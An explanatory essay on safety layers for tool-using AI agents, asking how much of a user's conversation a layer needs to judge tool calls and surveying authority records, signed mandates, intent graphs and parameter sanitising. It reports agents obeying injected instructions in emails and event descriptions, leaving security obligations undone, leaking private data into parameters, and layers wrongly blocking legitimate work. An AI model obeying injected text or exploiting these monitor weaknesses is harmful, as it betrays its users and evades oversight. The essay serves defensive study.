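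Feng and colleagues measured how common this is in programming, using tasks where a program can work properly and still be insecure. They counted only runs where the agent's program passed its functional tests, and had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons for any security failure. With GLM-5.3, 56.92% of these runs left an obligation unfulfilled and 30.00% contained a forbidden action. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%. In one run, an agent added a "remember me" function to a web application but no check for expired logins, so an old login kept working after it should have ended.

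The percentages depend on labels assigned by a model and on a benchmark designed to expose security faults, so they don't apply to an assistant that moves money. But they show that a layer could stop every forbidden action and still leave much of the danger.

Models still miss many unfulfilled obligations when they can read everything. Feng and colleagues gave 14 models the task and the full record of 240 runs, half of which had unfulfilled obligations. Two experienced software engineers had reviewed the correct answers. The best existing model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 48.97% of the obligations, and no existing model identified the exact set in more than 10% of runs. A model the researchers trained for this purpose found 57.52% and identified the exact set in 21.67% of runs.

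Even with full context, current models overlook around half of what an agent has left undone. Checking individual calls is a poor way to find these omissions anyway. It is better to check at the end of the task, when a program could compare the files the agent downloaded with the files it deleted. That comparison requires a log of tool calls, but not the woman's reasons for wanting the transfer. Other obligations, such as a promise to tell her once the money has arrived, do depend on the request.

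### When more context misleads the layer

Some layers use context to estimate how much the user's request and outside text, such as an email or a tool result, each contributed to an action the agent proposes. If outside text contributed most, the layer treats the action as a possible result of prompt injection. The blind rule that blocked transfers after an inbox was opened is a crude version of the same idea.

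But legitimate tasks also depend on outside text. If a user tells an agent to pay Alice without giving her account number, the agent has to look it up, and the result strongly influences the payment. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tests how such layers handle this, using 24 constructed cases. The cases keep the user's permission, the action and its effect the same, and change only whether one necessary value came from the user or from a legitimate tool.

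In all 24 cases, the score moved towards "attack" when the value came from the tool, whichever of the two language models was used to calculate it. Unauthorised actions scored as even more suspicious on average, so the measure does detect something about attacks. But the harmless change of source moved the score further than the loss of authorisation did. A threshold high enough to let through every authorised action in the test caught only 25% of the unauthorised ones with one model and 37.5% with the other.

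The woman's transfer is one such case because her assistant gets both account numbers from the bank. A layer that measures influence would rate her request as more suspicious than if she had typed the numbers herself.

Ahad and colleagues also tested two complete systems. In AgentWatcher, a language model examines the text that influenced the action and applies written rules. It distinguished usefully between authorised and unauthorised actions when the outside text agreed with the user, flagging four of the 24 authorised actions and 21 of the 24 unauthorised ones. When the outside text contradicted the user, it flagged all 48. AttriGuard checks whether the agent would still propose the action if outside text had less control over the agent. It blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that AttriGuard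 blocks unauthorised actions more often.

AttriGuard did better when the researchers let agents finish their tasks. With contradictory outside text present, the tracked unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without the defence and two of 70 with it. In 12 of 13 cases where AttriGuard blocked the unauthorised action, the agent went on to do what the user wanted. But in all nine cases where it blocked an authorised action, the user never got the authorised result. Those nine cases are a small sample from another system, but they give some reason to doubt that an agent can always recover from a wrong block by retrying.

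Information about wording can mislead a layer in a similar way. Xiao tested a guardrail that looks for replies resembling earlier emails, because the resemblance may mean that malicious instructions are spreading between agents. It flagged every reply in which an agent had correctly followed a request to quote a message or reuse a template, and missed eight of the 19 replies that did spread a malicious instruction. In both studies, the layers had plenty of text but did not measure whether the action was permitted.

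Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, doubts all model-based checks. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), he objects that AI-based protections against prompt injection are not deterministic, so the same input may get different answers. He prefers a sandbox, an isolated space with fixed limits on which files and network addresses the agent can reach. He also quotes the product's documentation, which warns that the layer may allow risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous or if the layer knows too little about the environment.

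Willison wrote this in March 2026, before the August results. Those results show that auto mode catches far more than inattentive people do, but they don't show that it is reliable against an attacker who can keep trying. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. Willison's objection applies equally to a model that reads the conversation and one that doesn't.

A sandbox is also subject to the limit on rules that can't see the conversation. It would stop every payment to an unknown bank, but any fixed limits that allow the woman's transfer also allow the thief's.

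## Can the layer learn what the user authorised without the conversation?

To tell the woman's two evenings apart, a layer doesn't need everything she wrote. It needs the fact that she asked for the transfer on the first evening and not on the second. Let *C* be the conversation and *S* a summary that the layer receives in its place. The summary is sufficient if, for every call *x* that the agent might propose:

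P(authorised | *x*, *S*) = P(authorised | *x*, *C*)

In words, if a layer has the call and the summary, also reading the conversation would not change its estimate of whether the user permitted the call, or its lowest possible error rate.

The conversation is trivially a sufficient summary of itself. For the transfer, "She is leaving her husband and wants 4,000 euros moved to her own account" is also sufficient, and so is "She wants 4,000 euros moved to her own account". Data minimisation calls for the least revealing summary that is still sufficient, so the summary should leave out the husband.

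The summary can be shorter if someone writes it after the agent has proposed the transfer, because "yes" or "no" is then enough. A summary written beforehand has to cover every call the agent might propose.

### A record for the transfer

An authority record is a summary in a fixed form, a short structured statement of what the user has permitted. Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AIRGuard*, describe a safety layer that keeps such a record in six fields. For the woman's transfer, with a limit on the amount added to the scope, it could look like this:

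| Field | Meaning | First evening |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Who gave the permission | The woman, through her login |
| Subject | Who received it | Her assistant, in this session |
| Allow set | Permitted kinds of action | List accounts, transfer money |
| Scope | What those actions may affect | From the shared account to her own, up to 4,000 euros |
| Lifetime | When the permission ends | After one transfer, or at midnight |
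| Default | What to do about any other action | Ask her |

On the second evening, the allow set would contain only reading and summarising email, so the layer would ask her before moving any money.

The record leaves out the separation, the husband and the shelter. Once the agent has proposed the transfer, the record adds little to the call except that she asked for it. But if she had written "but leave enough for the rent", the record would have to include that condition to be sufficient. And because it doesn't mention that her husband must not find out, the layer would have no basis for flagging it if the agent put the shelter's name in the memo.

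The issuer field enforces AIRGuard's main rule that outside content may inform an action but cannot authorise it. The bank's list of accounts informs the transfer by supplying two numbers. The thief's email may suggest a transfer but can't authorise one, because AIRGuard rejects any permission issued by an email, a web page or a tool result. AIRGuard therefore doesn't treat every lookup as suspicious, as layers that measure influence do. It also estimates the risk of each sensitive action, but a low estimate can't make up for missing permission.

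Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on AgentTrap, a benchmark with 91 attacks and 50 harmless tasks. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 36.3% of the time without a defence and 5.5% of the time with AIRGuard. On a second benchmark, agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 76% of harmless tasks under AIRGuard, compared with 52% and 42% under two other defences. The results don't show how well a record works by itself, because AIRGuard also receives the task and everything the agent has observed.

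The agent has read the conversation and could write the record, but an agent that obeys the thief's email could also write a record that permits his transfer. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the agent's account a smaller role. The agent must make specific claims about its action, such as the operation, target and amount, and a server compares them with facts from other sources. The server blocks the call if it finds a contradiction and refers uncertain cases to a person, and no claim can create permission. The server still needs an independent statement of what the user asked for, and there are at least four ways to get one.

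### Certificates issued by a gateway

In the first, a gateway reads the user's request and turns it into a short-lived certificate. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes this design. The certificate lists permitted and prohibited kinds of action, limits on what they may affect, a confidence score, the level of review and an expiry time. It also contains a hash of the request, a fingerprint that doesn't display the text but can be recomputed by anyone who has it. To stop attackers from reusing a certificate elsewhere, the design ties it to the user, the application, the session and the original message. The prototype so far ties it to the user, the application and the access key.

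A call is consistent with the certificate only if it passes five checks:

1. The tool performs a permitted kind of action. The transfer passes on the first evening. On the second, the certificate permits only reading and summarising, so the transfer fails here.
2. The resources in the call are within the certificate's limits. The money must leave the shared account and arrive in the woman's own.
3. Quantities and time ranges don't exceed the request. A transfer of 40,000 euros fails.
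4. The action's risk is compatible with the level of review. If payments require confirmation, the gateway can't make the transfer straight away.
5. The call involves no prohibited kind of action, such as changing who may use the account.

If a call fails any check, the gateway refuses it or asks for clarification. If it passes, the agent's ordinary permissions must still allow it, so a faulty certificate can't give the agent more access than it already had.

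The gateway never takes permission from attachments or tool results, but it does read the user's message, so an outside vendor running it would receive the shelter's name. Zhu and Wang recommend storing only limits and hashes, which reduces what a later leak would expose. A hash protects a short message poorly, though, since anyone who obtains it can hash likely sentences and look for a match.

The other weakness is the model that writes the certificate. Zhu and Wang had three open-weight models write certificates and choose the calls in 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests. The gateway accepted 40 improper actions as drafts for a person to review and executed none. It also completed none of 108 legitimate trials without review; 36 ended as drafts, and 67 failed because the agent's call was malformed.

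The gateway did much better in a separate test where the researchers wrote the certificates. Across 74 attacks and ambiguous requests, it accepted no improper call and hid every high-risk tool that the request didn't justify. In another test, the models identified the right kind of action in 73% to 85% of requests, but the exact resources in only 18% to 58%. Such a model might record that the woman wants a transfer but omit the 4,000-euro limit. When Zhu and Wang rescored the earlier trials with a stricter reading of the limits, the improper drafts fell from 40 to zero, but the legitimate ones also fell, from 36 to 15.

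### Mandates signed by the user

Payment companies want the user to approve the record herself. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records called mandates. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The agent states its interpretation of her request. She approves it by fingerprint or a similar method on a "trusted surface", a screen that the other parties trust to obtain informed consent. Her approval creates an open mandate containing her conditions. When the agent finds shoes that meet them, it closes the mandate for that purchase.

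Under AP2, the merchant receives a mandate that describes the goods, and the payment companies receive a separate one that authorises the payment. AP2 lists the content of the user's prompts among the information it is designed to protect, so no additional party reads the conversation.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* is a draft specification meant to provide evidence that an agent stayed within the authority a person delegated to it. Legal Context Protocol, a website on agent standards, describes its three signed layers. The first identifies the customer and lasts about a year. The second contains the customer's limits and lasts between 15 minutes and 30 days. The third records what the agent did and lasts about five minutes.

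*Verifiable Intent* relies on selective disclosure, which lets someone reveal part of a signed record and still prove that it is genuine:

1. The signer combines each item, such as the amount or the merchant, with its own random value and computes a hash.
2. The signature covers the list of hashes.
3. To reveal the amount, the holder sends the amount and its random value.
4. The recipient recomputes the hash and checks that it is on the signed list.

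The other items stay hidden, and the random values prevent anyone from finding them by guessing. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* reports that each party gets only what it needs to verify authorisation or resolve a dispute. The record can contain free text. It includes the customer's specific instructions to her agent, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards. If the woman had named the shelter in those instructions, selective disclosure could show a safety layer the 4,000 euros and hide the rest.

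If the agent misunderstands the woman, repeats back "up to 40,000 euros" and she signs without reading closely, the mandate is strong evidence for the wrong limit. The limits also concern only the transaction itself. Borthwick points out that *Verifiable Intent* has no constraints on outside conditions, such as whether the paying account has enough money, and has proposed adding them. These systems are also designed for purchases. AP2 starts with payments such as cards and leaves real-time bank transfers for later, so it couldn't yet cover her transfer.

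### Rules written before the agent reads anything else

A model can also translate the user's request into rules for that task, as in Sapien and Progent. Plain code can then check each tool call against the rules. If the model writes the rules before it sees any email or web page, nobody can influence the rules by planting instructions there.

In November 2026, Shavit tested this in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*. A model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, then writes a graph of the steps the task should need. Each step lists the permitted tools and sometimes restricts their parameters, and arrows show which steps must come first. Checking a call against the graph takes about six millionths of a second and needs no language model.

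In one task, a user asks who else is invited to a networking event and what their email addresses are. The graph contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains an instruction to email an attacker. The agent tries to obey, but the check blocks the email because sending email isn't in the graph.

Shavit replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo. On 76 test tasks, attacks had succeeded in 45.7% of attacked runs without a defence. The full check would have reduced this to 3.3%, but it also flagged at least one call in 40% of harmless tasks. A plain list of permitted tools provided most of the protection, while rules about the order of steps caused many of the false alarms.

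A lighter version dropped the order rules and let the agent look up the user's own data freely, because attacks usually cause harm only when the agent writes or sends something. It blocked a call in 8.8% of harmless tasks, compared with 31.1% for the full check. The share of attacks that reached a harmful step rose from 2.0% to 4.3%.

These figures come from recordings of a GPT-4o model from May 2024, and they assume that a blocked agent doesn't find another route. In a live trial with GPT-5.2 and no defence, the agent followed none of the 20 injected instructions, so there was nothing for the check to prevent.

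As in Sapien and Progent, the model that writes the rules reads the whole request, including private details. The graph can only contain limits that the request determines, and 61% of the steps left the parameters open. In the woman's case, the graph could fix the amount but not the account numbers, which the agent still has to get from the bank.

### A question on a separate screen

A confirmation screen asks the woman directly, so nothing else has to read her conversation. After the agent proposes the transfer, the bank's app shows her the amount, both accounts and the name of each account holder. The app takes these details from the call and the bank's records, because text from the agent could mislead her. Her answer is close to the shortest possible summary of what she authorised and, as in LEANGUARD's design, applies only to this call.

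*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) specifies that an agent should stop to ask when it is missing information, can't confirm a fact or reaches an authority gap, where the next step would make a binding commitment or a major change that the user hasn't clearly approved. At an authority gap, the system pauses, states the consequences and requests approval for that step. Fixed rules for each tool determine what counts as major, so the agent doesn't have to guess from the user's wording. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, enforcing such pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and scored 75% to 92% on usability in authorised scenarios.

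People may stop paying attention to approval requests, a problem already visible in Anthropic's test with paid testers. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South (2025) expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests and approve them by reflex. But users can judge a question about 4,000 euros leaving a shared account more easily than a shell command.

If the question appears on a tablet she shares with her husband, it could also expose her, because he could learn about the transfer before the money has moved.

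### Does the exposure only move?

Whoever writes a record from the conversation has to read the conversation, so the exposure may move from the safety layer to the writer without shrinking. If one vendor runs both, as when an outside company operates a certificate gateway, the woman gains little, because the company still reads her message in one program even if it promises not to read it in the next.

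The exposure shrinks if the writer runs where the text already is, such as at the company that runs the assistant or on the woman's own device. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, use a similar arrangement for enforcement. They assume that a policy already exists and check calls against it in the user's client program, which they trust more than the model or the remote tools. If a vendor still has a role, it would then receive the record and the call.

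But the vendor can't compare this record with the conversation, so it's unclear why the vendor should believe it. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* describes the same problem with scores that one company's agent passes to another's, such as "92% likely to match the user's intent". The second company can trust the score blindly, try to recompute it without the user's words, or demand the evidence, which would leak the first company's conversation logs.

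A record is more useful than a bare score because the vendor can check the call against the record's limits. If the woman has signed the record, the vendor can also confirm that she approved those limits. With an unsigned record that a model inferred from her messages, the vendor still has to trust the model, as it does with a score.

An employer also has reason to distrust these records, because an employee could write one that gives himself too much permission. Records should therefore only narrow what fixed rules already allow, as Zhu and Wang's certificates do. Then an employee who isn't allowed to export the customer database can't gain that right by writing it into a record.

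### What if the record doesn't cover the action?

Nobody can foresee every step of a task. Suppose the bank limits transfers from the shared account to 2,000 euros each, so the agent needs two transfers, but the record permits only one. Only the conversation shows that the user cares about the total. In Shavit's test, at least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that the graph omitted.

A broader record would fix this but would give the agent more room for mistakes. Zhu and Wang instead issue a new certificate for each stage of a task. If a user asks an agent to find duplicate records and delete the one she approves, the first certificate covers only searching and showing the results. The gateway issues the second once she has chosen a record and confirmed the deletion.

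If the record doesn't cover an action, the layer can also ask her. She can answer "The bank requires two transfers of 2,000 euros. Go ahead?" without revealing anything about the shelter. Stopping without asking can cost the user money. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* gives the example of an agent that pays a deposit on a flat, after which the letting agency demands the user's full bank history. A monitor correctly stops the exchange, but the user loses the deposit without a chance to negotiate.

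If the user changes her mind, a record of what she authorised goes out of date, just as a stored approval does, and someone has to notice and cancel it. A certificate can expire or its issuer can revoke it, but whatever writes the record has to keep reading the user's messages to know when to revoke it. If it runs on her own device, it can read them without sharing them with anyone else. A confirmation screen shown immediately before the transfer removes the need to keep reading them.

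### Can a purpose give everything away?

A record with the purpose "emergency money for leaving husband" would reveal the secret it was supposed to protect. The record can easily omit the purpose here, because the layer can compare the transfer with the user's permission without it. Zhu and Wang's certificates use ten broad classes, such as read, create, delete and export, none of which includes a reason.

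Removing the purpose from the record doesn't always hide it. For example, a month's record of tasks might permit a woman's assistant to contact a family lawyer, open a bank account, redirect her post and end a shared phone contract. No entry mentions her separation, but anyone who reads the list could infer it.

The writer could keep the list and release only the entry that matches the present call. Selective disclosure allows this even if the list is signed. When the agent proposes the transfer, the layer would receive only her permission for it. It would receive the entry about the lawyer only if the agent tried to contact one. Over the month, though, the calls together could reveal the same information as the full list.

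Sometimes a permission depends on what the action is for. If a user tells her assistant to pay for "anything the shelter needs", the layer can't judge a payment to a furniture shop without knowing what the money is for. Even the least revealing summary that let the layer judge the payment would then contain something she'd rather keep private. She would have to approve each payment herself or let the layer read more.

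### Can anyone verify what she intended?

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* argues that software cannot check intent the way it checks a budget, and it objects to the phrase "verified intent". Nobody can observe the user's state of mind, and her later feedback doesn't prove what she intended, since people put up with results they didn't ask for. The paper accepts that *Verifiable Intent* is cryptographically sound but considers the name misleading. The signature ties the amount, the merchant and the time window to her approval, but the agent can still misread any open-ended instructions in the record.

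It recommends reporting a pass or fail for the limits separately from an estimate, marked as uncertain, of whether the action matches what the user wanted.

The objection is right about intent, but authorisation is easier for a safety layer to check. Zhu and Wang define intent for their purposes as what the user's request expresses, excluding her unobservable state of mind. If the woman reads "4,000 euros to your own account" on the bank's screen and approves it, the bank can record her approval and later prove it. She authorised the transfer even if she regrets it or misunderstood the question.

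When a model infers the record from her messages, no such event backs it, so even her authorisation is an estimate. Auto mode's misreadings of consent show how such estimates go wrong. The sufficient summary is defined in terms of probabilities, so a record can be as good as the conversation and still leave doubt.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* would decide how much doubt is acceptable mainly by whether the action can be reversed. That is hard to judge for the transfer, because the call is the same on both evenings. The woman could undo it with one more payment on the first evening, but on the second the thief could empty her account within minutes. A layer that relies on an inferred record should therefore assume the worse case and ask her.

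## How much of the conversation do tool parameters give away?

So far, the memo on the woman's transfer has been one neutral word. But the agent writes the memo, and having just read why she wants the money, it could write "Leaving my husband" within the 20-character limit in the bank's rule set. The memo would then reveal her reason to a layer that receives only the call, even though the conversation was withheld to hide it. The memo would also appear on the statement of the shared account, where her husband could read it.

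Restricting a layer to parameters therefore protects her only as far as the agent keeps private details out of them.

### How often agents copy private details

*ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on office tasks that need several tools. For each task, a table specifies which private facts each tool needs. For example, a patient's symptom belongs in the clinical record but not in the payment. The agents worked with simulated business systems that logged every parameter they received. Nobody attacked the agents during the tests.

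On the 1,150 tasks written for the benchmark, the models scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the work. They also sent a private fact to a tool that had no use for it in 17% to 29% of the cases where they could have. The rate was 51% for tickets, the written requests that staff pass between departments. The facts leaked mainly through free text. More than 80% of the message, description and work-note fields that the agents filled in contained at least one fact that the tool shouldn't have received.

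In one case, GPT-5.5 arranged an outpatient visit and then wrote a handover note for the administrative team. The team needed only the status and the next step, but the note included the patient's name, phone number, symptom, department, insurance type and the last digits of a payment card. Hu and colleagues designed their tasks to contain many private facts, so this kind of disclosure is probably less frequent in everyday use, but a bank memo is also a free-text field and could expose private details in the same way.

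Loosely defined free-text parameters are common. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) cites a survey of 2,344 tool specifications for OpenAI's custom GPTs, 36.9% of which had at least one. Agents also collect more data than they need, which gives them more to copy into tool calls. In *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the ten models tested fetched unnecessary personal data in 7% to 52% of 1,182 cases. Running the agent locally doesn't prevent this kind of leak. *Shadow Data in Tool Calls* (Shabista, Gupta and Raunak, 2026) gives the example of a local agent that asks a weather service about the weather at the user's doctor's office and sends the exact coordinates.

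A call that delegates work to another agent can give away the most. Suppose the woman's assistant uses `delegate(agent, task)` to ask a housing agent to find her a flat. The housing agent needs a budget, an area and a date. But Li and Xu (2026) observe in *ToolMinimize* that such calls typically include the full conversation context, even when the subtask needs only a small part. The `task` parameter could then include the separation, the shelter and the 4,000 euros, and a layer that checks parameters would receive all of it.

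### Can a program clean the parameters?

Telling the agent to be discreet is the simplest remedy, and Li and Xu tested it first. They gave 20 everyday requests, such as emailing a manager to ask for a day off, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B. With ordinary instructions, 81% to 88% of the tool calls contained private data that the tool didn't need, and all three models told the manager about the user's panic attacks. With explicit instructions to protect privacy, including examples, the share was still 36% for GPT-4o, 50% for Claude and 76% for Llama. Five kinds of request, including searches about child custody, leaked private data regardless of the instructions. The sample is small and the models date from 2024, but Hu and colleagues' results show that copying persists in much newer models.

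ToolMinimize, the program Li and Xu built in response, intercepts each call after the agent writes the parameters and before the tool runs. It first looks for private data in ten categories, using text patterns, a list of sensitive places, and inference rules (for example, "bankruptcy attorney" suggests financial trouble). Each category has a sensitivity from 1 to 4. Health, finances and direct identifiers get 4, addresses and family relationships 3, routines and intentions 2, and hints 1.

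It then calculates a privacy cost for the call:

privacy cost = sum over all items of (sensitivity × exposure × necessity)

Exposure depends on who runs the tool. It is 0.2 if the tool is software on the user's device, 0.5 if the same provider runs it, 0.8 if an outside company runs it under a data contract, and 1 if an outside company runs it without one. Necessity is 0 if the tool needs the field's content and 1 if it doesn't, so only unnecessary data is counted.

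In Li and Xu's example, a user asks about the weather near her oncologist, and the agent sends the name and full address of a cancer centre to a weather service with no data contract. The name scores 4, the street 3 and the postcode 3, for a total of 10. The service needs only the city, and sending "New York, NY" instead reduces the total to 0.

Suppose the transfer's memo mentions both the husband and the shelter. If the program classifies them as a relationship and a location, and the bank as a company under contract, the disclosure score is (3 + 3) × 0.8 = 4.8. The account numbers are financial data, but they add nothing to the score because the bank needs them to move the money.

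Finally, the program rewrites the call. It can delete an optional field, make a value less precise, insert a made-up value in the right format, or shorten a value, for example by rounding coordinates. The memo is optional, so the program would delete it.

On 307 calls written by the three models, this reduced the privacy loss by 81% to 92%. Blocking calls would have been a poor substitute. In another comparison on 60 scenarios, a checker that blocked every call containing highly sensitive data left slightly less data exposed, but it let only 3% of the scenarios go ahead.

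These reductions count only the data that the program detected. Its basic version detected 43.5% of direct identifiers, or 73.9% with name-recognition software added, and whatever it missed went to the tool unchanged. The program also leaves the whole text of an email unchanged because it treats all of it as necessary. In an optional step, a language model judges whether the task needs each detected item. This raised the reduction to between 85% and 96% but took about 0.8 seconds per call.

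Li and Xu report that every rewritten call remained valid, meaning it had the right form and kept the required fields. But a valid call can still fail at its task. When they ran 20 tasks on simulated tools, 16 gave an equivalent result. The other four were requests for directions, which failed because the program had deleted the address.

### Source, need and recipient

Before a call leaves the agent, Fu and Fu's system, ArguShield, checks where each value came from, whether the task needs it, and whether the tool is an appropriate recipient. It sends a value immediately only if all three checks support sending it. If a value might help but the user hasn't clearly authorised its release, ArguShield holds it back and asks her. A phone number taken from her profile for a hotel booking is one example. It removes anything the task doesn't justify or the recipient shouldn't have. ArguShield should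 remove "leaving my husband" because the transfer doesn't need it, even though the phrase came from a legitimate source, the user herself.

Fu and Fu tested ArguShield with four models on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. Without protection, the agents released 84% of the values they should have withheld or asked about in standard tasks, and 76% in tasks with stricter limits. ArguShield reduced these figures to 9% and 6%. Fu and Fu simulated the user's answers instead of asking real people. Task success was 97% on both sets if the simulated user approved every request, and about 93% if she refused them all. About a fifth of the values led to a question, which could become tiring for real users.

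Instructions alone had a different effect here than in Li and Xu's test. The newer models released at most 8% of the values they should have withheld, but completed only 48% to 87% of the tasks, compared with 93% to 100% without the instructions.

The remaining leaks matter for the woman. ArguShield still released 2% or less of the medical, financial and similar values that it should have held back, but 55% of the preferences, scheduling details and contextual details in standard tasks. Fu and Fu consider this second group low-consequence, but for someone in hiding, a contextual detail such as "only after she has moved out" may be the most dangerous information in the call.

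### What do harmless calls reveal together?

Even with perfectly clean parameters, a layer learns something from the order, time and place of the calls. Suppose the woman's assistant makes these four:

- at 21:14, a transfer of 4,000 euros from a shared account to the user's own;
- at 21:20, a taxi from her home for one adult and two children, one way;
- at 21:31, the cancellation of Saturday's dinner with her husband's parents;
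- at 8:05 the next morning, a search for primary schools near the taxi's destination.

None of the calls mentions a separation or a shelter, but together the calls suggest that she has left with the children, as well as when she left and where they are.

The best measurements of this effect are older and come from telephone records. Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016), in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, examined records of calls and text messages without their content. According to Stanford University's *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016), more than 800 volunteers supplied the numbers, times and lengths of over 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts. One participant had called a cardiologist, a local pharmacy and a heart monitor hotline, and the researchers inferred an irregular heartbeat.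 Another had often called a firearms dealer and a rifle manufacturer's support line, and probably owned a semi-automatic rifle.

The researchers described their data as small and unrepresentative (quoted in Boing Boing, 2016), so we can't use the study to estimate how often such inferences succeed. But an agent's tool calls usually contain more information than a phone record. The taxi booking includes a destination and the number of passengers, while a phone record would show only that she had called a taxi company.

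*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that the encrypted traffic between users and agents has recognisable patterns. An observer who can't read the traffic can still infer what an agent is doing, which agent it is, and attributes of the user such as occupation.

A safety layer can combine such clues more easily than any single tool can if it checks every call. The bank receives only the transfer, and the taxi company only the booking, but the layer receives both. Removing unneeded private details from each call separately helps only partly, because some details must stay for the tool to work, such as a taxi's destination. In 13 tasks with several calls, ToolMinimize reduced the number of private items that appeared in more than one call from 17 to five.

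The layer also has a good reason to keep a log, because knowing that the agent had just opened an inbox helps it tell the woman's two evenings apart. That clue is useful only for minutes, while Stanford's researchers drew their inferences from about six months of records. An operator who deletes the log when a task ends would therefore keep most of the benefit and prevent the longer patterns from accumulating.

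### Showing the layer less

A layer often needs to know something about a value without needing the value itself. Another program can therefore replace it with a token, a range or the answer to a yes-or-no question. For the transfer, the options could look like this:

| Parameter | Full value | Token | Range or type | Yes-or-no fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | Number of the shared account | `A1` | A joint account | The user is a holder: yes |
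| to | Number of her own account | `A2` | An account at the same bank | It is the user's own account: yes |
| amount | 4,000 euros | `N1` | Up to 5,000 euros | Within the approved limit: yes |
| memo | "Leaving my husband" | `T1` | Text of under 20 characters | The memo is empty: no |

A token is a stand-in that means nothing by itself. If the same account always gets the same token during a task, the layer can still check that the destination was on the list the bank returned, but it can't tell whose account it is.

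A safety layer that sees only a range can check it against a fixed limit, but it can miss an error below that limit. For example, if the woman approved 4,000 euros and the agent proposes 4,900, both amounts fall within "up to 5,000".

The yes-or-no fact reveals the least and often fits the rule best, since the ownership rule needs only the answer. That answer should come from the bank, not from an agent that an attacker may control. Giving outsiders limited access to personal records predates language-model agents. De Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues (2014) built *openPDS*, a system in which people store their own data, such as location and phone logs, and decide in detail what third parties can access.

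Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection*, tested tokens that a local program can turn back into the original values. Their aim is to keep those values from the company that runs the language model. The process has four steps:

1. A program on a trusted machine replaces each protected value with a handle, such as `h7` for a patient's number.
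2. The remote model works with the handles and writes a call such as `lookup(patient=h7)`.
3. The local program restores the real number and runs the call.
4. It replaces the protected values in the result before the model receives it.

In one test, the agent had to write programs that query hospital records, using earlier queries as examples. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the remote model, the results were:

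| Protection | Trials that exposed a protected value | Programs that ran |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 97.8% |
| Permanent masking | 0.3% | 59.3% |
| Handles for whole fields | 0.3% | 61.7% |
| Handles for the protected words only | 1.0% | 92.3% |

Permanent masking hides the values well, but the tool never receives the originals. Replacing whole fields also removes text that the model needs to write a working program. Agents gave the right answer in 84% of trials when only the protected words were replaced with handles, compared with 52% when whole fields were replaced. With MiniMax-M2.5, the rates were 77% and 6%.

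Protection was weaker in a shopping test, where 7% to 12% of trials still exposed a protected value. Without guidance on what to look for in that kind of data, the local program let a value through in 89% of trials with DeepSeek. The method therefore depends on how well the local program identifies private data.

Li and colleagues counted a leak only when a protected value appeared in exact or nearly exact form, so they can't rule out that a reader could infer it from the remaining text. Such inferences are easy with free text. For example, "Leaving `h4` tonight, staying at `h5`" hides both names but still reveals the plan to leave tonight. For a safety layer, replacing the whole memo would be safer, since the layer doesn't have to write a working program from it.

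### When the layer needs the hidden fact

Hiding the recipient protects the woman's privacy most when the payment goes to a shelter or a divorce lawyer. But the recipient is also the best evidence in the tool call that a thief has entered his own account number. A layer that receives only `A2` can't distinguish these payments.

Suppose a bank's safety layer checks 1,000 payments. Of these, 900 go to the customer's own accounts, and five of them are unauthorised. The other 100 go to recipients the customer has never paid before, and 60 of them are unauthorised. A layer that can distinguish the two groups could allow the first and block the second, which would let through five unauthorised payments and stop 40 legitimate ones. If tokens hide the difference, the layer has to treat all 1,000 alike. Allowing them all would let through 65 unauthorised payments, and blocking them all would stop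 935 legitimate ones.

The layer can avoid this without account numbers, because "own account: yes" or "new recipient: yes" would separate the groups just as well. As with a summary of the conversation, the layer loses nothing if it receives every fact its rule uses.

However, someone has to choose the facts in advance. A layer that receives only whether a recipient is new can't detect that 30 customers have all just paid the same new account, which might indicate fraud. The bank could add a fact such as how many other customers have recently paid that account, but only after someone has thought of that kind of fraud. Li and Xu's failed requests for directions show the same conflict for a tool, because the map service needed the sensitive address itself.

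### Hidden from whom?

Most of these systems protect data from the company that operates the tool, while Li and colleagues' system protects it from the company that runs the model. None was designed to protect data from a safety layer, and each has to read private data to work.

| System | Keeps data from | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| ToolMinimize | The tool's operator | The parameters, plus the user's task in the optional step |
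| ArguShield | The tool's operator | The user's request, her profile, earlier results and the parameters |
| Li and colleagues' handles | The model's operator | The agent's stored records and tool results, with the real values |

ArguShield has to compare the memo with what the woman wrote to establish that "Leaving my husband" came from her. If a security vendor ran ArguShield as its safety layer, the bank would receive less information about her, but the vendor would receive more. The basic version of ToolMinimize doesn't need the conversation, but it reads the original memo. Like the writer of an authority record, such a program keeps her information from an outside safety layer only if it runs where her messages already are.

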